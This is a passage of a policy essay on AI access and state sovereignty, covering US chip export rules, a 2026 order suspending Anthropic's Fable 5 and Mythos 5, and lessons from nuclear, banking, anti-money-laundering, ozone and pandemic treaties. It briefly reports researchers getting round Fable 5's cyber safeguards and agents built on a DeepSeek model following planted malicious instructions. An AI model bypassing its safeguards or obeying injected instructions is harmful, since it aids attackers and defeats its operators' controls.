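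The restriction still applies after the chips are sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that later starts serving such a customer must get American permission for chips it has already installed. Suppliers must also keep records of who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not provide this information, American officials will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

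Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the final customer is, because the department sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report every month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company must apply for one. This difference in treatment is probably the most damaging part of the rule for a government that wants infrastructure sovereignty.

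The department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or trade blacklists. This gives foreign governments a strong reason to police their data centres on America's behalf, even though they do not have to sign anything. Malaysia's trade minister said at about the same time that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Malaysia has its own reasons to want that information, and the timing does not prove that American pressure produced the policy.

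The rule also formally repealed the 2025 tiers. For most countries, the new rule is lighter than the tiers would have been, since it sets no national cap and lets a Kenyan data centre, for example, buy freely if it avoids restricted customers. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that about 40 countries already needed licences before the rule.

Good relations with Washington gave only partial protection. Singapore, Israel and the Emirates had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the rule came out. Singapore still went on the list of five. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Emirates also need licences, except for deals that involve only preapproved entities. It adds that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the two statuses that let foreign factories ship their chips without a licence.

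### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, so that they could find weaknesses in software before attackers did.

Anthropic received an export-control order at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes the order, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic needed an individual licence before giving either of two models to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The term excludes foreigners who are lawful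 residents of the United States, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, but it covered some of Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

#### The reason for the order

Lutnick's letter cited legal powers over emerging technology and over items that a foreign military intelligence service might use, but did not say what the danger was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws.

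That account comes from the company subject to the order. The administration says that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic did not respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

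#### How long it lasted

On 26 June the department let a list of more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, just under nineteen days after it went offline. American defenders of critical systems had regained access to Mythos 5 first. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban had included cyber defenders in partner countries. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government whether to restore their access.

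The order probably did little direct damage. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few services can have depended on it, and customers could switch to older models. The same order would have been far more serious if hospitals had been using the model for two years.

The terms of the models' return matter more for other states. In a letter described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Foreign users' access now depends partly on promises between Anthropic and the American government, which no foreign government helped to negotiate.

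#### Doubts about the legal basis

American lawyers doubt that the Commerce Department had the power it used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export unless the user receives the underlying technology or source code. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives only the answer. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. Harvard Law Review expects the department to respond that a rival could copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers.

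An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, so a foreign government still can't rely on a court ruling that such orders are illegal. It may also get no warning of the next one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters, though never before one so broad. By contrast, the January 2025 rule set out its control on model weights publicly, but the November 2026 rule removed that control.

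### How allied governments responded

On 14 June the European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. The Commission called the order another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty.

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. President Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models can be dangerous, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" response, Newsday (2026) reports. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, argued that Europe and the United States would both gain from sharing the best models because they already use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

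The French government also changed what it buys. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a civil service tool based on Mistral's models and said France could not rely on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that he also named a French replacement for the American software company Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency, although Palantir said its contract was still fully in effect. In Canada, Carney said the ban showed the danger of relying too much on certain models.

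Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order may have been a legitimate security response or a clumsy one, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Events support this view, since Americans also lost access and Washington demanded nothing from any foreign government. These facts would also make it very hard to treat the order as unlawful coercion. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) describes the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. The two views are compatible, because even if the US government did not intend to hurt its allies, it has learned that it can switch off a model worldwide in one evening.

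The United States may also have lost customers because of the order. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) argues that the order undercut the administration's own programme to export complete AI systems. A foreign health ministry choosing between suppliers now has a reason to rate the American one lower.

### How some states got restricted models

Anthropic was deciding which foreigners could use its strongest cyber models before the government stepped in. In April 2026 it gave a preview of Mythos to a small group of mostly American companies. The European Commission asked for access for weeks without getting it, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Banks and power companies in Europe had to wait while American companies looked for flaws in software that both used.

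By early June the programme, called Project Glasswing, was expanding from about 50 organisations to about 200. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* lists fifteen countries with new partners: Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, eight other European states, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. The list is incomplete, but it includes no African or Latin American country and mostly follows existing alliances. The new partners include the South Korean companies that make memory for AI chips.

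Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release under voluntary agreements since 2023, and developers value its expertise, but this has not guaranteed it access. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

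In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute could again test the latest models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

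British officials therefore used persuasion to regain what an American decision had taken from them, and no treaty was involved at either stage. Kenya has no comparable institute and no monarch who could host a summit.

### Chinese minerals and open models

China controls a different part of the supply chain, rare-earth metals and magnets. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven of the metals and the magnets made from them. The requirement covered every country, and some carmakers and suppliers in Europe and Japan soon had to stop production lines, although their governments had not imposed the tariffs. The same magnets go into chip-making machines and the motors of computer disk drives.

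In October 2025 China went further and copied the American technique of controlling exports of goods made abroad. A foreign manufacturer would need Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would decide case by case on applications involving the most advanced chips or AI with military potential. China suspended the rule for a year, until 10 November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce. The Netherlands or South Korea could have lost supplies under the rule and regained them under the truce without taking part in either decision.

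On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, because it feared that the owner was moving technology out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and car factories in several countries began to run short of them. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November, after China had started to let shipments through. They cited constructive talks, so it is uncertain how much the shortage influenced them, but the block clearly made the order harder to keep. Nexperia's chips are cheap and old-fashioned, which shows that a country can have leverage without controlling the most advanced products.

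Chinese open models are another source of supply, and a state that has already downloaded one would still have it if the United States issued another order like that of June 2026. If Anthropic's tests are right, Kimi K2.7 could have done the work that prompted that order. This would make the model useful to a country's cyber defenders, but it would also make it unclear how much the order could have protected anyone.

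Running a downloaded model still requires chips. Moonshot's original Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so the weights alone fill about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so a ministry would need two servers, and more to serve many users at once. The sixteen H100s in two servers cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices. Most governments can afford that, but a ministry in Brazil would now need an American licence to import the chips, and Huawei's chips carry the legal risk described above.

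An open-weight model also becomes outdated, and China could restrict the next one. China has required permission to export some AI technology since 2020, when it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its control list, which complicated the sale of TikTok. Quality and security are also concerns. In 2025 the US government's testing centre reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were twelve times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result. Other countries therefore have good reason to repeat the test, and open weights let them do so without anyone's permission.

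### Whether any proposed agreement would have helped in June

Most of the agreements discussed so far deal with who may build or buy AI, and very few would stop a supplier from withdrawing it. Some texts in the table date from after June 2026, so the result for those is hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Relevant terms | Effect on the June episode |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Bans training above 10^24 FLOP; gives no right to use hosted models | Fable 5 would probably not have existed; no protection for access to older models |
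| Stauffacher's narrow core | Safety duties paired with open models and regional computing centres | The order could still have come, but more states would have had a substitute running |
| Certification and the Secure Chips Agreement | Conditions a state must meet to trade or buy chips | None, because neither obliges anyone to supply a model |
| New Delhi declaration | Voluntary measures; respect for national sovereignty | None |
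| WAICO | Matches countries with suppliers of AI | Might have helped members find a Chinese replacement |
| September and Paris calls | Shared test results and incident reports | Allies could have judged the reported flaw sooner, but would still have lost access |
| San Francisco Declaration | Joint protection of sensitive technologies; no promise of supply | None, and its definitions could be used to justify a similar order |
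| Coalition of middle powers | Shared computers and perhaps a joint model | Softer for members, if the substitute was ready |

The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would exempt certain countries or companies from American bans on foreign access, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models, sources say* (2026). This was the only idea that addressed the problem directly. It would have helped with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a short list of organisations it already knew. For Fable 5, an exemption for all French citizens, for example, would have been useless at first because Anthropic could not tell who was French. The company would need a way to sort customers before the next emergency.

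The scheme would also leave the United States free to choose and drop partners. When Lutnick readmitted American organisations on 26 June, he kept the right to change the list "at any time". An exemption on those terms would have shortened the outage for France or Japan but would not have secured them against another, and it would not have helped Peru.

A binding supply agreement could do more to protect a partner's access while recognising that a model may be dangerous. The supplying state could promise thirty days' notice of any cut-off and, in a real emergency, an explanation to the partner's testing institute within two days. Hospitals, power companies and cyber defenders could keep their access while the two sides examined the evidence. Under such an agreement, the United States could still have issued its June order, but officials would have had to show their allies a reason. Anthropic's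 account suggests that the allies would have criticised the evidence.

The United States would insist on a national security exception, and the agreement's value to its partners would depend on how that exception was worded. The 1956 treaty that Nicaragua relied on allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, so the International Court of Justice could review the trade embargo and find that it was not necessary. Many later agreements allow whatever a party itself "considers" necessary. If a supply agreement used that wording, a partner cut off as in June 2026 would have very few grounds to challenge the decision.

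## What earlier two-tier agreements did to weaker states

Advocates of limits on frontier AI often promise that a state can accept special rules for one dangerous technology and stay free in everything else. Stauffacher cites bank regulation and the nuclear treaty in support, and Belfield also borrows from the nuclear treaty. Weaker states that accepted such bargains in the past nearly always kept their legal independence, but they had much less control over the conditions that richer states added later.

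### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 permanently divides its members into two groups. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In return, all members promise to negotiate on disarmament. Article IV also recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge.

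Article IV names no amount, deadline or supplier, so a country that gets nothing can hardly show that anyone broke it. The IAEA has a fund for technical help, but contributions are voluntary. The fund's target in the early 2020s was roughly €90 million a year for about 150 countries, or some €600,000 each. The money has helped hospitals treat cancer and farmers control pests, but it does not buy reactors, which a country must get from a willing supplier. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that suppliers mostly used them to strengthen allies and other strategic partners.

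#### Conditions added after the bargain

At first, inspectors mainly checked the material a government had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The protocol is voluntary, and most states have accepted it.

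Supplier states then made it harder to refuse inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of meetings after India's 1974 nuclear test, now has 48 member governments and works by consensus, without a treaty. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to non-weapon states that put all their nuclear activities under inspection. In 2011 the group made the Additional Protocol a condition for buying the technology to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Brazil and Argentina, which had refused the protocol, were members and got the group to accept their joint inspection system as an alternative. Egypt had also refused the protocol but was not a member, so it had no vote on the rule.

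The United Arab Emirates went further in a 2009 agreement with the United States and gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. It now has four South Korean reactors. Other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty insist that Article IV protects these activities. The Emirati government made a lawful choice and got something valuable in return, but it was bargaining over what the treaty calls an "inalienable right".

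#### The exemption for India

India never joined the treaty, and it built its first bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In September 2008 the suppliers nevertheless exempted India from the 1992 condition, after heavy American lobbying. India agreed to keep its moratorium on nuclear tests and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, but it could use the other eight as it liked. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected to the exemption at first, but gave way.

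India thus got civilian nuclear trade while keeping its weapons, although every non-weapon member had to forgo weapons to qualify for the same trade. The exemption had a serious defence, since it brought more Indian reactors under inspection. But it also showed loyal members that the suppliers would change the rules for a large outsider they wanted as a partner.

#### Results and limits of the comparison

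In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. In a 2016 statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced the chance that a state would pursue a bomb, even after they accounted for states with little interest in one being more likely to join. Non-weapon states gained from this too, because their neighbours did not acquire nuclear weapons. But they lost most of their leverage over disarmament in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely and so gave up the option of letting it lapse.

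Belfield points out that AI chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. But inspectors can weigh uranium, and it cannot be copied over the internet the way a model's weights can. The same AI model can also help both a hospital and a weapons laboratory, whereas reactor fuel usually needs further enrichment or reprocessing before it can be used in a bomb.

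*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that IAEA inspections apply largely to regional powers and that great powers have never accepted anything as invasive. It also finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is therefore a poor precedent for a treaty meant to bind the frontier states, the United States and China, although it is a precedent for restraining states like Peru or Japan.

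### Bank regulation

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the main international standards for banks. Central banks from ten rich countries set it up in 1974. It admitted the other large economies after the 2008 crisis and now has members from 28 jurisdictions. Members decide by consensus, and under the committee's charter their decisions have no legal force, so each government must put the standards into its own law.

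#### How the rules pick out the largest banks

The rules for "global systemically important banks" date from 2011. Regulators score each large bank in five equally weighted categories, including size and cross-border business. A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for all banks in the sample, measured in hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 2 per cent of the total in every category would score 200.

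Any bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The bank with a score of 200 must hold extra capital equal to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. If those assets came to $500 billion, the extra capital would be $5 billion. The requirement rises with the score, up to 3.5 per cent in the current top group. Only about 30 banks are normally on the list, all with headquarters in North America, Europe, China or Japan.

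Large banks have more capital than they did before the 2008 financial crisis, but the rules adopted since then have not ended public rescues. Credit Suisse was on the list of global systemically important banks in March 2023, when the Swiss authorities had to arrange its sale to UBS with state support.

The same committee also wrote Basel II and Basel III, long sets of standards for all internationally active banks, and many governments outside the committee adopted parts of them for purely domestic banks too. So governments did not leave the rest of banking alone, contrary to what Stauffacher suggests. Without these broader standards, a country like Rwanda could have ignored the committee's work.

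#### Why outsiders adopted the standards

Nobody could legally make developing countries adopt the Basel standards. Emily Jones and her colleagues examined why some did in *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), which covers ten countries and the West African monetary union. They found that politicians who wanted foreign investment or a regional financial centre adopted the standards as a sign of quality, which was important in Rwanda and Ghana. Banks that were expanding abroad wanted to reassure foreign regulators. Supervisors also learned from colleagues at international meetings what a modern regulator was expected to do, and in West Africa the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank encouraged adoption.

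Some governments resisted the pressure. Ethiopia kept foreign banks out at the time and saw little reason to adopt the newer standards. Angola, Nigeria and Vietnam adopted rules but did not fully enforce them, which the book calls "mock compliance". This preserved some freedom in practice, but it took up the time of scarce supervisors and misled the public about how safe the banks were.

The committee made one concession to countries that were catching up, in a related standard that the Financial Stability Board issued in 2015. It required the largest banks to have enough capital and debt to absorb losses in a failure, and gave those from emerging economies about six more years to comply. In practice, this helped four Chinese banks. Rwanda got no comparable timetable for Basel III, although it could adopt the standards as slowly as it wished.

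An AI agreement with a high compute threshold could spread in the same way. Peru might copy rules for frontier developers because investors or lenders took them as a sign of good government, even though Peru had no such developer. In other respects, banking is an easier case than AI. Regulators had decades of experience with capital ratios, and accountants can estimate a failed bank's losses. No regulator has an equally tested measure of whether an AI model is safe. American and Chinese regulators also share an interest in their banks surviving a crisis, while their governments see a lead in AI as a military advantage.

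### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how much a small group can change other countries' laws without a treaty. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has 40 members, 38 of them governments. Its standards are not legally binding, but more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them. Most have done so through regional bodies that can speak at FATF meetings but do not take part in its decisions as full members.

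#### How a listing works

Assessors from other countries first review a government's laws and how well it enforces them. A country that does badly normally has a year to improve. If FATF still finds serious gaps, it agrees an action plan with the government and puts the country on what people call the grey list. The country stays there until it completes the plan and a visiting team confirms the results. For the few countries on the black list, such as Iran and North Korea, FATF asks all governments to require stricter checks or impose further restrictions.

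When FATF grey-lists a country, some banks respond by asking for more documents, charging more or closing accounts. FATF does not ask them to stop dealing with the country, but they fear fines from their own regulators. Julia Morse calls this market enforcement in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). She finds that listed countries were more likely than similar unlisted ones to criminalize terrorist financing in the way FATF required.

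The Philippines felt this pressure early, when FATF put it on its first blacklist in June 2000. Congress passed a law against money laundering in September 2001, just before a deadline for penalties. FATF judged the law too weak and threatened penalties again, and Congress amended it in March 2003. FATF took the country off the list in 2005. The Philippines gained a law against a real crime, but its legislators had worked to a timetable and a standard set by a group in which it had no vote.

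#### What listing does to capital flows

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF published the best-known estimate in 2021, using data on 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) on average. Direct investment fell by about 3 per cent of GDP, and portfolio investment and other flows, including bank loans, accounted for the rest of the decline.

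That is a very large effect, and other researchers have found much smaller ones. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki reported in 2016 that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad through SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, but sent no fewer. A 2017 study by Olga Balakina and two colleagues found no general effect of blacklisting on international bank flows. The three studies measured different things. In all of them, the effect of listing is hard to isolate because FATF tends to list countries when their institutions are in trouble, and investors may be leaving anyway. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which other influences to control for, but no method can fully separate the effect of listing from the effect of those troubles.

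A finance minister who thinks listing might cost 7.6 per cent of GDP has reason to change the law before researchers agree on the figure, even if the true one is close to zero. J. C. Sharman interviewed officials in several small states and found that some adopted the standards because of blacklisting, even though they doubted that the rules would reduce crime at home.

FATF has also listed its own members, including South Africa and Türkiye, so its tiers are less rigid than those in the nuclear treaty. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for failing to make companies reveal their real owners, but it did well enough in other areas to stay off the list. In 2024 FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and those with large financial sectors. The poorest countries are now normally reviewed for listing only if they pose a significant risk, and those under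 review get two years to improve.

The certification of AI jurisdictions that Trager and colleagues propose would resemble FATF more than aviation, but the safety reason for it is weaker. Criminals can move money through almost any country with a bank, so a gap in a small state's law can matter everywhere. By contrast, few countries have enough chips for a frontier training run, so listing Malawi for lacking a licensing law would pressure Malawi but do almost nothing about the systems that worry most people.

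### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging of the five cases. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. All UN member states have joined, and they have eliminated about 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022, the ozone layer over most of the world should recover to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

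#### More time and money for poorer states

The Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay their duties by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. Rich countries stopped almost all CFC production and use in 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Both groups would eventually have the same duties, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never promised.

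China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. For example, it can pay the extra cost of the equipment a refrigerator factory needs to work with a safer gas. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since contributed more than $4 billion to the fund, with shares based on the UN's scale for dividing costs.

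Developing countries also help run the fund. They hold seven of the 14 seats on its committee, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of both developing and developed countries. The 1990 amendment says their ability to comply "will depend upon" the funding and technology they get. A country that cannot comply because this help has failed may notify the secretariat, and the parties cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the notice.

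#### Votes that bind everyone

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covers without asking each state to ratify the change. They try to reach consensus first and vote if they can't. The 1987 rules required the support of two-thirds of the parties present, provided they accounted for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the largest users. Since 1990, a change has needed two-thirds of the parties present, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The change binds even states that voted against it. Adding new groups of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

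This gives a single country less legal protection than a veto would, but developing countries as a group can block any decision. In 2007 the parties agreed by consensus to move the phase-out date for another group of chemicals in developing countries from 2040 to 2030, with a promise of enough funding.

#### The trade limits

The protocol also punished states that stayed out. From 1990 its parties stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-parties and restricted trade with them in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party was exempt if the parties agreed that it was complying anyway. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these threats did much to bring in reluctant states. As more countries joined, the remaining outsiders had fewer trading partners for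 these goods.

The treaty with the best record therefore also relied on terms imposed from outside. Developing countries had less reason to resent this, since the fund paid their costs and exemption depended on their conduct rather than their diplomatic ties.

The Montreal Protocol would be hard to repeat with AI. Chemical companies had replacements for CFCs within a few years, some of them profitable, but nobody can offer a harmless substitute for the military and economic advantages of the strongest AI. Scientists could also check compliance by testing the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of a banned CFC and later traced much of the gas to eastern China, where the authorities acted against illegal production. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air. Finally, a factory can calculate the cost of a new cooling system, but estimates of what would be lost by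 giving up a more capable model are mostly guesswork.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization's (WHO) pandemic agreement of 2025 tests whether an explicit clause can reassure governments that fear for their sovereignty. Under Article 22(2), nothing in the agreement gives the secretariat, including the director-general, authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, or to require travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns (WHO, 2025).

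#### Why negotiators added the clause

The October 2023 draft had an article on the secretariat but no such clause. The clause was in the draft by April 2024, and an AFP report carried by Medical Xpress (2024) linked it to efforts to counter false claims that WHO could take over national health policy. WHO quoted the clause when Devex asked about protests against the agreement. Scholars who had advised WHO wrote in Think Global Health (2024) that such claims were "categorically false", in part because a treaty binds only states that consent to it. The clause therefore mostly confirmed limits on WHO that would have applied anyway.

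Some governments sought weaker obligations as well as reassurance. According to *China and the WHO pandemic treaty*, Chinese negotiators said that WHO should investigate outbreaks only with the affected country's consent, and proposed replacing a duty not to "cause damage" to other countries with a duty to consider their interests. *Pandemic treaty textual analysis* finds that an early draft stated the duty to avoid damage, but the proposed agreement omitted it and had stronger language on sovereign rights.

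Denying the secretariat power over lockdowns protects Malawi and China alike without disadvantaging other countries. Removing a duty to avoid harm abroad was a separate change, and it mainly protects the state where an outbreak starts. Removing such a duty from an AI agreement would protect the state where a dangerous system was trained.

#### Whether the clause won over doubtful states

The clause did not persuade every government. Slovakia called for a committee vote in May 2025, in which 124 countries voted for the agreement, none voted against, and 11 abstained. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) quotes the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, as saying that the text "violates the principle of the sovereignty of the member states". Third World Network's *WHO* (2025) reports that Italy explained its abstention by citing the need to reaffirm sovereignty over public health.

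Most of the other abstainers gave different reasons. Poland had not finished its domestic review, Bulgaria disliked the process for negotiating an annex, and Iran wanted binding promises on access to medicines and technology. Russia complained of attempts to turn the agreement into a tool of coercion. Israeli members of parliament warned in April 2024 of harm to the country's sovereignty, according to *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*. But when Israel abstained a year later, its stated concern was the annex.

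The United States was absent from the vote, as WSWS's *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025) notes. It left WHO on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). No clause about the secretariat could have kept in a government that wanted to leave. The clause may have made it easier for some of the 124 states to vote yes, but their speeches do not show how many would otherwise have held back.

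#### The dispute that the clause left open

No state has signed the agreement, because states must first agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Poorer countries want firm guarantees that they will get the vaccines made from any virus samples they share, while richer ones want samples and genetic data to reach researchers quickly and with few conditions. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation, but the annex must specify who participates and on what terms.

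The annex was due in May 2026. That September, Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute said the agreement was in "continued limbo", according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Contrary to that headline, the agreement had not been signed. Talks in November ended without a text, and governments now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

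Funding became less certain as the text developed. The 2023 WHO draft included a fund with annual contributions from the parties. The final text drops the compulsory contribution and instead sets up a mechanism to coordinate finance, with each party asked to help raise money within its "available resources". *Intellectual Property Rights and Global Access to Health Technologies During Pandemics* quotes the medicines expert Ellen 't Hoen as finding "few hard new obligations" in the final text. Weaker states keep their freedom under such a text largely because it places few obligations on any state, including the rich states whose help they wanted.

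Poorer countries have more bargaining power here than they would in talks on AI, because a new virus can appear anywhere and vaccine makers need samples from wherever it does. Frontier developers do not depend on Malawi for anything as urgent. If negotiators cannot reach agreement when poor states hold something that rich states need, Stauffacher's exchange of safety duties for access to AI will probably be even harder to negotiate.

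### Five design features compared

| Agreement | Vote on rule changes | Staged duties | Funded transfers | Treatment of non-parties or non-members | Sovereignty clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Amendments need all five weapon states; suppliers set trade conditions separately | None; the two tiers are permanent | Article IV promise and a voluntary fund | Suppliers restrict nuclear trade, with an exemption for India | A right to peaceful nuclear energy and to withdraw |
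| Basel standards | Committee members only | More time for the largest banks of emerging economies | Technical advice; no compliance fund | No formal penalty; pressure from investors, lenders and foreign regulators | Charter denies the committee's decisions legal force |
| FATF | Members only, by consensus | Since 2024, more time for the poorest countries | Technical advice; no compliance fund | Public listing, for members too | None comparable; standards are not binding |
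| Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds, with a majority in each group; timetable changes bind all | Ten extra years at first | Multilateral Fund pays agreed extra costs | Trade limits, unless the state complies | None comparable |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, not yet in force | One vote each; amendments bind only states that accept them | No separate timetable; many duties apply "as appropriate" | Mechanism to coordinate mostly voluntary money | No trade penalty | Denies the secretariat power over national law |

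The comparison gives little support to the idea that a sovereignty clause alone protects policy autonomy. The Basel Committee disclaims legal authority, yet its standards spread to countries with no seat on it. The Montreal Protocol has no clause like the one in the WHO pandemic agreement and lets a majority bind a dissenting state, yet developing countries had more control over it than over any other system that has operated so far. Five cases cannot prove a general rule, and the ozone problem was easier to solve than most. But the pandemic agreement's clause restrains WHO officials, while the pressure in the nuclear, banking and money-laundering cases came from suppliers, investors and foreign regulators.

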